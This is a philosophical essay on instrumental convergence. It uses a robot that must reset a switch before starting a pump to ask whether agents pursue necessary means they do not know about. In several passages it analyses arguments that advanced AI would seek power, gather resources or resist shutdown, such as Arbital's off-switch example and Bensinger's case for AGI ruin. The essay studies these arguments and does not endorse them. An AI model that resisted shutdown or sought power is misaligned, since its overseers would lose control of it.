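# Do goal-directed agents pursue steps they do not know they need?

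## The claim that capable agents pursue what their goals require

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have a use for many of the same things. Money is useful to both a collector and a traveller, and an agent that no longer exists can seldom do much to advance any goal. Philosophers and computer scientists use the idea to predict how a capable agent will behave without knowing its ultimate goal. It is best known from the debate on artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that advanced systems will try to gain resources or power, or resist shutdown, whatever tasks their designers give them.

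The prediction goes from what a goal requires to what an agent does. Something has to connect the two, and the obvious candidate is the agent's own understanding that a step is required. But an agent may have no idea that a step is necessary for its goal. What it does then depends on the kind of ignorance it has, and a small example helps distinguish the kinds.

### Goals, models and policies

Suppose a robot's goal is to have a pump running by evening, and it gains 10 points if it succeeds. The pump starts only after someone resets a switch in another room, and the robot loses 3 points in time and battery by going there to reset it. The pump's start button is close by and the robot loses no points by pressing it, but the button has no effect before the reset.

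The running pump is the robot's *final goal*, something it values for its own sake. Resetting the switch is a *necessary means* because no plan available to the robot would get the pump running without it. *The link* is the causal dependence of the goal on this step. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because the agent expects it to serve a final goal. The reset may also become an instrumental goal, but that depends on the robot, not on how the pump works.

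People often pursue instrumental goals without caring about them for their own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of plane tickets. Travellers don't need to enjoy buying tickets; they buy them because they want to go somewhere and expect the purchase to get them there. An agent pursues a step *as a means* when it takes the step because, according to its own model, the step helps achieve the goal. A robot that bumps into the switch in passing has not pursued it as a means, and strictly speaking, a robot that visits the switch out of habit hasn't either. Arbital describes how an artificial system could form such a habit. Programmers give the system more computing power, it does better at its task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement. The system may end up gathering computing power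 without understanding why that helps.

The *environment* is how the world responds to actions, and the *agent's model* is how the agent believes the world responds. In the environment, pressing start before resetting the switch does nothing, but in a robot's model it may start the pump every time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation or history, such as "if nobody has reset the switch, go and reset it; otherwise press start". A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has evidence. The robot might begin with a probability of one half that the switch matters.

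To compute the *expected utility* of a policy, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that policy and adds up the results. The standard idealisation, which Arbital uses too, has the agent choose

$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi],$$

that is, the policy π, out of a set Π of candidates, with the highest expected value of the utility U. Ignorance can get into this formula at two points. The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. And a real agent can only compare the policies it is able to come up with, so Π may leave out the one that works.

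Theorists often model sequential choices as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the pump problem, the states record where the robot is, whether the switch is in its reset position and whether the pump is running. Pressing start gets the pump running with probability 1 if the switch has been reset and probability 0 otherwise. The rewards are 10 for the pump and −3 for the trip. (Many versions also discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, for some γ below 1, but this is unnecessary for one evening's work.) Under the environment's actual transition probabilities, the policy that includes the reset earns 7 and the policy that omits it earns 0. A robot that plans with other probabilities will calculate different figures and act on those.

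### From useful to pursued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form, building on earlier papers in which Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives". Bostrom writes that some things are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, resources and better technology. For example, an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist. Bostrom takes the usefulness of these things to imply a second claim, that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

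David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, several things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom asserts the first claim and that the second follows from it. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, had already remarked that the official thesis "includes within it an inference", but he takes the second claim to be about what it would be instrumentally *rational* for an agent to pursue. Predicting what agents will in fact do requires Thorstad's version, which is about their actual behavior.

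Neither Thorstad nor Gallow thinks the inference is a good one, but their objections don't depend on ignorance. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. He says money would help him with many of his, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Arbital adds an example in which a better means is available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one.

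In all three cases the agent sees that the means would work but declines it for some other reason. The pump example removes those reasons. The robot has a single goal, so nothing competes with it. The reset loses 3 and gains 10, and no alternative is better because there is no other route. Goal Realization's claim about useful means holds here in its strongest form, yet the robot may still never go near the switch, because it does not know that the pump depends on the switch. Ignorance is therefore a separate way for the inference to fail, and it would remain even if Thorstad's and Gallow's objections were both answered.

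### The argument in numbered premises

Written out for a single agent and a single necessary step, the reasoning runs like this:

1. No plan open to the agent reaches the goal without the step.
2. The agent has the goal.
3. The agent believes in the link, that is, it believes the goal depends on the step.
4. The step is open to the agent and worth its cost, by the agent's own reckoning too.
5. The agent does whatever its model rates best.
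6. So the agent pursues the step as a means.

Writers usually leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it and not on premise 1. A robot that wrongly believes it must first pull a disconnected lever will pull it, provided the effort seems worth it. The agent acts on what it believes is necessary, so whether a step is really necessary matters to the prediction only insofar as it makes the agent likely to come to believe so. That likelihood depends on learning and evidence, and the definition of a necessary means does not settle it.

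Premise 5 is about what the agent does, and it is weaker than the philosophers' instrumental principle, which says a rational agent is *required* to take the means to its ends. Some people doubt even premise 5 for artificial systems, because such systems may not be well described as having goals and optimising for them. Thorstad mentions this worry but sets it aside.

The omission of premise 3 is clearest in short restatements of the thesis. Thorstad collects several from recent philosophical papers, all of which define convergence only by the usefulness of certain subgoals for a wide variety of final goals. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, traces self-protection and resource acquisition in advanced systems to their usefulness for virtually any final goal, and its restatement of the thesis does not mention what the system knows. *The Veto Variable* (2026),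 which treats human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goal, quotes Bostrom and takes the convergence result as grounds for expecting a sufficiently capable agent "to discover this on its own". But a result about what serves an agent's goals is not grounds for expecting the agent to discover it. If the discovery is likely, it must be because the agent is sufficiently capable, and that claim needs its own argument. The formal theorems about power-seeking do not obviously supply one, since they rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.

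Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reconstructs Bostrom's argument as a valid one with no premise about beliefs. The first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second, which Sharadin goes on to attack, is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. The argument needs no premise about beliefs because its conclusion is only about what agents have reason to do. In Sharadin's example, if you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. But if you do not know about the holes, you will put it up anyway. And if you have forgotten that there is a sound umbrella at the bottom of your bag,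 you have a reason to open it but will get wet. Predicting what you will do therefore also requires a premise about what you believe.

Bostrom partly states the premise that capable agents recognise what their goals require. He writes that a more intelligent agent "is more likely to recognize the true instrumental reasons for its ...", and for this reason he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that far exceeds any human at instrumental reasoning. He distinguishes the reasons that apply to an agent from those it recognises, and grants that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. He also uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so his definition implies some connection between intelligence and seeing what one's goals require. It is less clear how tight that connection is, because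 an agent can be skilled at reasoning with a model that lacks the relevant facts.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the belief a separate condition. The systems he worries about must plan, which means choosing actions using a model of what those actions cause. They must also have "strategic awareness", meaning models that represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, since its models cover only the Go board. It can look many moves ahead but cannot represent the fact that somebody could switch it off. Carlsmith adds that a system with a suitable model must also use it when making plans.

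Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the same two conditions, premises 3 and 5, in an example about off-switches. An AI would resist someone reaching for the switch if it knew that it was a computer with an off-switch and that its goals would suffer if it were off, and if it chose its actions by their consequences. A companion article, *big picture awareness*, places the start of the worry at the point where the agent understands its own situation. The agent could reach that point because its programmers teach it the facts, because it is general enough to learn them unaided, or because it is good enough at improving itself to become that general. The more careful statements of the thesis therefore include premise 3 as a restriction on which agents they cover, but others tend to omit it when they repeat the thesis in a sentence.

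### Five robots and one switch

Saying that an agent "lacks what it needs" can mean that it lacks the means or that it lacks the knowledge. A robot that finds the door to the switch room locked lacks the means. It knows what it wants to do but cannot do it, so premise 4 fails, and a key would solve the problem. A robot that stands beside the switch with the door open, but does not know that the pump depends on the switch, lacks the knowledge. In this case premise 3 fails, and a key would not help. Extra strength, money or speed often solves the first problem but can leave the second unchanged.

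The robots in what follows differ only in what they know. Each can reach the switch, has the goal of getting the pump running, and takes the action its model rates best. Suppose for now that there is time for only one attempt before evening, so no robot can press the button, see that nothing happens and reconsider.

The *informed* robot's model includes the link as certain. The robot compares 7 with 0, goes to the switch, and ends up with its pump.

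The *uncertain* robot gives the link a probability p between 0 and 1, and believes that if there is no link, the start button alone will do. Resetting the switch first yields 10 − 3 = 7 in either case. Pressing start straight away yields 10 if the switch is irrelevant and 0 if it matters, for an expected value of 10(1 − p). The trip is the better choice when 7 exceeds 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.3. At p = 0.5 the comparison is 7 against 5, so the robot makes the trip. At p = 0.2 it is 7 against 8, so the robot skips the trip and fails if the switch matters. The threshold is the value lost by taking the step divided by the value of the goal, so an agent will take a doubtful precaution if the goal is valuable enough. Premise 3 therefore does not require full knowledge of the link, and a moderate suspicion will often be enough.

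The *falsely certain* robot has the switch in its model but is sure that the switch does not affect the pump. It sets p at 0, compares 10 with 7, presses the button and gets nothing. It would have made the same choice with p at 0.01, by 9.9 to 7. Its arithmetic is correct, and a faster processor would not change its choice.

The *unaware* robot has never conceived of the switch. It behaves like the falsely certain robot, going straight to the button. But it has no p, not even one set at 0, because its model does not contain the hypothesis. The set of policies it compares also contains none that include the reset.

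Economists and logicians who study unawareness have had some trouble distinguishing these last two conditions. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) contrasts unawareness with uncertainty, in which the agent can conceive of the proposition, and criticises a tradition, going back to Modica and Rustichini in 1994, that defines unawareness in terms of knowledge. On that definition, nobody can be both aware of a proposition and overconfident about it. The falsely certain robot would then, oddly, count as unaware of what it is sure about, even though it has it in mind. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) approaches the distinction through choice. Decision theorists call an event "null" when an agent's preferences give it no weight, much as if its probability were zero. The paper sets out a framework in which an agent that is unaware of an event can behave differently from one that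 treats it as null. For the pump, an informal test is to mention the switch, which gives the unaware robot a new possibility to think about but tells the falsely certain robot nothing new.

The remaining case is the robot with *known unawareness*, which believes there is something it has not thought of but cannot say what. For example, its copy of the manual might break off after the words "before pressing start, also". *Preference-Based Unawareness* refers to a small literature that calls this state "awareness of unawareness". The robot cannot work out whether a trip to the other room is worth 3, because nothing in its model represents the switch. Unlike the unaware robot, though, it believes something that gives it a reason to look around before it touches the button.

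## What makes a step necessary for a goal

The five robots differ in what they know, but the reset is necessary for all of them. A precise definition shows why. Let s be the state the agent starts from, g the goal and m the step. Let Π be the set of policies available to the agent, and write Pr(g | π, s) for the probability that an agent following policy π from s ever reaches g. Then m is necessary for g from s if

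$$\Pr(g \mid \pi, s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ that avoids } m.$$

A policy avoids m if an agent that follows it has no chance of taking m. The definition must also require that at least one policy in Π has some chance of reaching g. Otherwise every step would count as necessary for a goal that no policy can reach.

In the pump problem, a policy that avoids the reset leaves the switch as it was, so pressing start works with probability 0. The formula depends on the start state, the goal, the step, the policies and the environment's probabilities, but not on what the agent believes. It therefore gives the same result for the informed robot and the unaware one.

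This only works if "available" means that the agent could physically carry the policy out. If Π included only the policies an agent considers, none of the unaware robot's policies would reach the goal, so the proviso would fail and the reset would no longer count as necessary, simply because the robot didn't know about it. The physical reading also has the odd consequence that finding things out is seldom strictly necessary. A robot facing a safe whose code is 471 can dial 471 without having read the code. That policy is available, even though the robot has no reason to choose it over 999 others.

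### Necessary and merely helpful steps

Many steps matter to a goal without being necessary for it. To measure how much they matter, one can borrow a quantity from research on Markov decision processes, the highest probability of reaching a target that any policy achieves. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) gives a formula for it and notes that linear programming computes it, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) works with the same quantity. The importance of m is then how far this maximum falls when the agent has to do without m:

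$$\Delta(m) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \Pr(g \mid \pi, s) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\ \pi \text{ avoids } m} \Pr(g \mid \pi, s).$$

A step is necessary if its second maximum is 0. The table shows the results of this test for the pump and three variations on it, all with time for only one press of the button.

| Situation | Best chance overall | Best chance if the robot does not reset the switch | Drop | Is the robot's reset necessary? |
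|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Worn pump that starts 6 times in 10 after a reset | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Colleague who happens to reset the switch one evening in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Second switch that does the same job | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The drop is larger with the colleague than with the worn pump, but only the worn pump makes the reset necessary. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) distinguishes the sufficiency of a cause, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, from its necessity, which is the probability of no effect given no cause. If the robot always presses start in the end, the reset has sufficiency 0.6 and necessity 1 with the worn pump, and sufficiency 1 and necessity 0.9 with the colleague around.

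The second switch shows that a drop of 0 doesn't make a step useless. The robot needs at least one of the switches, but either will do. The same is often true of sources of money. A traveller may need some way to pay for a ticket without needing any particular source of income.

### How planners find necessary steps

A planner is a program that takes a description of the possible actions, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011; first published in 2004) defines a *landmark* as a fact that holds at some point during every plan that works. Landmarks are facts rather than actions. With the helpful colleague around, the robot does not need to reset the switch itself, but "the switch is in its reset position" is still a landmark.

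Hoffmann and colleagues describe an action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. They prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in all cases. They therefore approximate the answer in two stages.

The program first works backwards from the goal. It collects the earliest actions that could achieve the goal, and any precondition they all share becomes a candidate. It then repeats this for each candidate. For example, only pressing start gets the pump running, and in a correct description this requires the switch to be in its reset position, so that position becomes a candidate. Only the reset action puts the switch there, and that action requires the robot to be in the switch room, so being in the switch room becomes a candidate too.

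The program then tests each candidate fact by removing every action that adds it and checking whether the goal is still reachable, assuming that no action undoes anything. Without the reset action the pump never runs, so the reset position is a landmark. The assumption makes the problem easier, so a goal that is unreachable in the test is also unreachable in the real problem. The same assumption causes the program to miss some real landmarks.

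Hoffmann and colleagues give an example of a candidate that fails the test. A traveller can get from A to D by a short road through E or a longer one through B and C. Working backwards, the program looks only at the earliest way of arriving at D and proposes E. But when it removes the roads into E, the traveller can still reach D through B and C, so it discards E.

In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) extend landmarks to actions with chance outcomes. They define a landmark as a condition that holds at some time in every history that reaches the goal, under any policy. For an action that the agent can always decline, this matches the definition of necessity above. To find landmarks, they replace each action that has chance outcomes with one deterministic action per possible outcome, so the planner can choose which outcome occurs. Any condition that every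 plan still needs in this changed problem is a landmark of the original problem.

Knowing the landmarks can greatly reduce a planner's search. Suppose there are 10 choices at each step and the goal is 6 steps away. A blind search covers about a million sequences. If landmarks divide the route into three stretches of two steps each, then in the best case the planner searches about 100 sequences per stretch, or 300 in all. Chan and colleagues warn that a planner that heads for one landmark after another can reach a point from which it can no longer get to the goal, so their algorithm weighs progress towards the next landmark against progress towards the goal itself. It outperformed the standard method in five of six test domains.

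These methods all start from a supplied action model, and they find what is necessary *according to that model*. If the description of "press start" omits the precondition about the switch, as in the falsely certain robot's model, the same program will find no landmark that involves the switch, even though it makes no mistakes.

Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, study descriptions with gaps of this kind. Their example is a gas burner that might need someone to press a spark button. They list the doubtful preconditions and effects. If there are K of these, there are 2^K possible models, and only one is true, but which one is unknown. The pump has one doubtful precondition and so two models, and the reset position is a landmark in only one of them. They report that most planners for incomplete models assume the best case,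 in which doubtful preconditions do not have to hold. Such a planner would send even the uncertain robot straight to the start button. They use the term *overlooked landmark* for a fact that every valid plan needs but that the approximate search failed to detect, which makes sense only if a step can be necessary without anyone having found it.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Bostrom's thesis covers anything that raises an agent's chances of achieving its goal, including means that are helpful but not necessary. Sharadin argues that we cannot assess such claims until we know what it takes for an action to *promote* a goal. He considers two families of answers. Neither was designed with ignorant agents in mind, so both are worth testing on the robots.

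According to probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline. If the baseline is the goal's probability when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. But an applicant who will get the job as long as he doesn't pester the committee promotes his goal by doing nothing. Another possible baseline is the goal's probability just before the action. In Sharadin's counterexample to this, an academic will very probably publish regularly, so he has about a 91% chance of tenure. His chance is 75% if he publishes only sporadically and 0.1% if he publishes nothing. On this baseline, publishing sporadically works against tenure, even though it makes tenure far more likely than publishing nothing would.

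The before-and-after baseline gives even worse results for the robots. The informed robot is certain to reset the switch, so the probability of a running pump is already 1 before the reset, and the reset cannot raise it. If a falsely certain robot knocks the switch into position by accident, the probability rises from nearly 0 to 1. On this baseline, the reset would promote the goal of the robot that doesn't know about the link but not that of the robot that does.

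Sharadin favours a contrastive version, on which an action promotes a goal only *rather than* some other action:

$$\Pr(G \mid A \text{ does } \varphi) > \Pr(G \mid A \text{ does } \psi).$$

If the probabilities describe the environment, the goal has a probability of 1 when the robot resets the switch first and 0 when it goes straight to the button, so resetting promotes the goal for every robot. If they are the robot's own probabilities, resetting promotes the goal only for some robots. The uncertain robot with p at 0.5 compares 1 with 0.5, so resetting promotes its goal. The falsely certain robot compares 1 with 1, so resetting doesn't, and the unaware robot has no figure to compare. Sharadin's umbrella example suggests the environmental reading, since the holes alone are enough to remove the reason to put the umbrella up. On that reading, an agent can have a strong reason to take a step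 it has never heard of. If the probabilities are the agent's own, the claim that resources promote almost any goal is partly about what agents believe, so it needs evidence about their beliefs.

Even on the environmental reading, ignorance can matter because it affects what the agent does next. All the robots eventually press start, so a reset helps all of them. But picking up a key may not make a robot more likely to get the pump running if the robot doesn't know that the key opens the door to the switch room. Necessity and the drop Δ assume that the agent makes the best possible use of each step, whereas the probability of success given an action depends on how the agent will actually use it. Money, for example, raises an agent's chances only if the agent would spend it on something useful.

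According to the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if the world in which the agent acts matches the content of the goal better than the world before. If you want to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain you count brings the world closer to what you want. The account has trouble with the reset, because just after it the pump is still silent. The world then matches "the pump is running" no better than it did a minute earlier, even though the goal is unreachable without the reset. Sharadin allows that a world in which an agent acquires resources fits its goal better if the goal involves acquiring them, "say, as a necessary means". By the same reasoning, the reset promotes the goal, but only if a goal's content includes whatever the environment happens to make necessary for it. Either way, whether the reset promotes the goal does not depend on what the agent knows.

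Sharadin uses these accounts to argue against Bostrom. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be alarming, but it often doesn't promote the agent's goal. If you want a stick of gum, a million dollars is no better than one. In terms of the drop, the first dollar may be necessary and the rest contribute 0. Goals without a natural end, such as calculating digits of pi, are harder for his argument because *having* more always seems to help. He replies that *trying to get* extreme resources is difficult and can go badly wrong, so it need not promote the goal more than trying to get a moderate amount.

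### Is the danger in the plans or in the planner?

Some writers on AI risk think one can predict an agent's dangerous steps without considering its psychology. If they are right, the argument doesn't need premise 3, that the agent believes in the link. Rob Bensinger defends this view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at something so hard usually involve acquiring great capabilities, and they are likelier to succeed if they also gather resources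 and remove threats. He writes that "the danger is in the cognitive work", and he sees instrumental convergence as a property of the plans themselves.

Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that Bensinger's claim is about most *plans* that achieve a hard goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most *goals*. Turner calls Bensinger's claim success-conditioned convergence. He grants that reality limits which plans can work, but something still has to choose among the plans that do. By "AI psychology" he means whatever affects that choice, including the agent's goals, its heuristics and the way it searches. Drawing plans at random, weighted by length, is itself an assumption about how an AI chooses.

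Turner measures reality's contribution by what he calls the alignment tax, the success probability an agent gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. This has the same form as Δ, with "do something dangerous" in place of m. If no safe plan has any chance of success, danger is strictly necessary, and Turner agrees that the danger then lies in the task, whatever the agent is like. If a safe plan could succeed, whether the agent restricts itself to safe plans depends on the agent. Bensinger claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, so he isn't claiming strict necessity.

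The pump example shows that a step can appear in most successful plans without being necessary. If we ignore the walking and treat a plan as any sequence of ten actions, each either "reset" or "press start", there are 1,024 possible plans. In 1,013 of them, a press comes somewhere after a reset, which gets the pump running. All 1,013 include a reset, and 1,004 include more than one. Yet the informed robot will reset the switch only once, because it loses 3 points for each reset. Weighting short plans heavily enough would make repeated resets rare, but every successful plan would still include at least one reset under any weighting.

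Bensinger argues separately that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that resemble randomly sampled plans more than plans by brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected to a related picture of training as a random draw from all neural networks that perform well. The commenter argued that the usual training method favours simple networks, so the draw should be from the simple ones.

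A commenter on Turner's article defended Bensinger's kind of explanation with an analogy. If you slide a door across the opening between two equal containers of gas, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided. That explanation is still good even though you could, in principle, track the particles and work the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only. In the same way, "most programs that produce a brain emulation also kill humanity" might explain why a particular AI did so, even though someone could in principle have built a safer one. The commenter left open whether the analogy holds, and thought Turner had not settled it. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs *as opposed to* the way we draw from it.

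The commenter is right that the mere possibility of choosing differently is a weak reply. But counting arrangements explains the gas because someone closing a door normally ignores where the particles are. An agent that compares plans does consider what they contain, and designers try to influence which plans it prefers. To apply Bensinger's point to an actual system, one would have to show that the system either favours dangerous plans or ignores danger when choosing, as the person closing the door ignores the particles. Turner himself thinks someone could validly make a conjecture of this sort, that optimising hard for success produces systems that select dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common.

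If a step is strictly necessary, it occurred whenever the agent succeeded, however the agent chose its plan and whether or not it knew what the step was for. Suppose 500 informed robots and 500 falsely certain ones each face their own pump, and 2% of the falsely certain ones knock the switch into position by accident. All 500 informed robots succeed, and so do 10 of the others. The robot reset the switch in all 510 successes and knew why in about 98% of them.

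When a step is merely helpful, the share of successes that include it depends on the agent. If every robot has the colleague who resets the switch one evening in ten, the informed robots still make the trip, so they reset the switch themselves in all of their successes. A falsely certain robot now succeeds with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, and it touches the switch itself in only about 17% of those successes.

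Assuming success also leaves out how likely success was. If 1,000 robots were falsely certain and had no colleague, about 20 pumps would be running by evening. A reset would have come first in all 20 cases, and the other 980 robots would have gone straight to the button.

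## Whether rationality requires taking a means one does not know about

Saying that an agent "must" take a step its goal requires may mean only that the agent will fail otherwise. In that sense, even the unaware robot must reset the switch. It can also mean that rationality demands the step, so that an agent that omits it is making a mistake in its thinking. The philosophers who have stated this demand most carefully make it depend on what the agent believes. If rationality instead demanded every necessary means, known or unknown, a perfectly rational agent would take them all, and the argument would not need premise 3.

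### The belief inside the instrumental principle

Philosophers call this demand the instrumental principle. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, formulates it as a requirement of "means-ends coherence". If you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend the means or give up either the intended end or the belief. In his example, someone intends to travel to New York this afternoon and believes he will get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket, but does not intend to buy one.

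Intending something is more than wanting it. Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality* that you can rationally want both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film that is showing for the last time, but it would be irrational to intend both. In this sense, a robot intends to get the pump running if it has settled on doing so.

Let I(x) mean that the agent intends x, B(x) that it believes x, and R[x] that rationality requires x. For an end E and a means M, Brunero's requirement is then

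$$R\big[\,\big(I(E) \wedge B(E \text{ only if } I(M))\big) \rightarrow I(M)\,\big].$$

An agent violates this requirement by intending E, having the belief and not intending M. The informed robot would do this if it intended to get the pump running but did not intend to reset the switch. The falsely certain robot does not violate the requirement, because it believes that the start button will work by itself. The unaware robot does not violate it either, because it has no belief about the switch. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon, 2011) states that omitting a means one does not know about is not practically irrational, and therefore uses "the means" as shorthand for the *known* necessary means.

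False beliefs about necessary means affect an agent's coherence just as much as true ones. The robot that wrongly believes it must first pull a disconnected lever is incoherent if it keeps its goal and that belief but does not intend to pull the lever, even though pulling it would not affect the pump.

John Broome's version, which Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out in full, splits the belief into two. Rationality requires that you intend M if

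1. you intend E,
2. you believe that E would not come about without M, and
3. you believe that M would not come about unless you intended it.

The last condition makes an exception for means that will come about anyway. In Broome's example, you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and believe you must wake at six to do so, but you know that your neighbour's braying donkey wakes you at six every morning. You therefore do not need to intend to wake at six. The exception also covers some things people do themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a dentist who believes she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she may expect to cause it whether she intends it or not. She does need to intend to use her instruments, because she will not use them otherwise.

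A robot could make the same exception and be wrong. Suppose it knows that the pump depends on the switch but believes that a colleague resets the switch every evening. It goes straight to the start button, but tonight the colleague is ill and the switch has not been reset. The robot fails even though it knew the pump depended on the switch, and it has not violated Broome's requirement. Premise 4 of the numbered argument fails here, because a robot that expects someone else to reset the switch will not think the trip is worth 3 points.

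Both versions are about outright belief, so they hardly apply to the uncertain robot. With p at 0.5, the robot does not believe that the pump depends on the switch, so it could skip the trip without being incoherent in Brunero's sense. But it would then be choosing an option it values at 5 over one it values at 7. Rippon allows that a complete account of instrumental rationality would presumably include further principles, and a rule about expected utility would cover this case.

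An agent can believe something outright and still have some doubt, and then the two kinds of rule may conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to arrive on time and believes he can do so only by stealing his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do. He also thinks there is a very small chance that he could make it by bike. Similarly, suppose a robot gives the link a probability of 0.95, which we may count as believing in it, and the trip would lose it 9.8 points instead of 3. The trip is then worth 0.2 and pressing start without it is worth 0.5, so the robot does better to press start. If it still intends to get the pump running, it is incoherent by Brunero's standard, even though it has made the best choice by its own figures. The encyclopedia suggests that such an agent should perhaps have the *goal* of succeeding without the intention, which would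 remove the conflict.

### Three ways out of incoherence

In the formula, R applies to the whole conditional, so philosophers call the requirement *wide-scope*. The narrow-scope alternative is

$$\big(I(E) \wedge B(E \text{ only if } I(M))\big) \rightarrow R[\,I(M)\,].$$

The difference matters when the end or the means is bad. Suppose a student intends to pass a class and believes that he will pass only if he cheats. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend to cheat just because he has that intention and belief. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that he avoid the combination of intending to pass, believing that he must cheat and not intending to cheat. It does not follow from his having the intention and the belief that rationality requires him to intend to cheat. Rippon compares this to an argument about necessity.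 Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But it does not follow from the cat's being on the mat that something is *necessarily* on the mat.

Brunero notes that the traveller can escape his incoherence by forming the intention to buy a ticket, giving up on going to New York this afternoon, or revising his belief that he needs a ticket. Similarly, an informed robot that does not yet intend to reset the switch can form that intention, abandon the pump, or stop believing that the switch and the pump are linked.

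If someone erased the robot's record of the link, the robot would take the third way out and become coherent at once, but it would also become almost certain to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* reports a related objection, that giving up the belief seems less rational than intending the means or dropping the end, although the wide-scope requirement treats all three alike. One possible answer is that the rules for belief account for the difference. The robot has grounds for revising its belief that it needs the first switch if it discovers a second one, but not if it merely dislikes the trip. But accepting this answer means conceding that coherence between ends and means is a modest achievement, since an agent can reach it by losing the knowledge it needs.

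### Reasons the agent does not know it has

Suppose the pump is there to keep a cellar dry, and the cellar is flooding. There is surely a reason to reset the switch even before the robot opens the manual. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) defends a general principle along these lines, the *facilitative principle*: if you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to you that would make it possible. Someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive there, or to take the train or the bus.

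Raz writes that the existence and force of such reasons "do not depend on their existence or force being recognized" by the people who have them. They depend on circumstances. If he has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, he has a reason to buy a plane ticket, unless a strike has stopped all flights. On his principle, the strike should remove his reason to buy the ticket even before he hears of it.

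Every plan that would get the pump running begins with the reset, so the unaware robot, like the informed one, has a reason to adopt a plan that includes it. This is a reason for the plan as a whole. Raz thinks we have a reason to take a single step of a plan only if we have adopted the plan and are pursuing it. The unaware robot has not adopted any plan that includes the reset, but it has a reason to adopt one whether or not it has thought of it.

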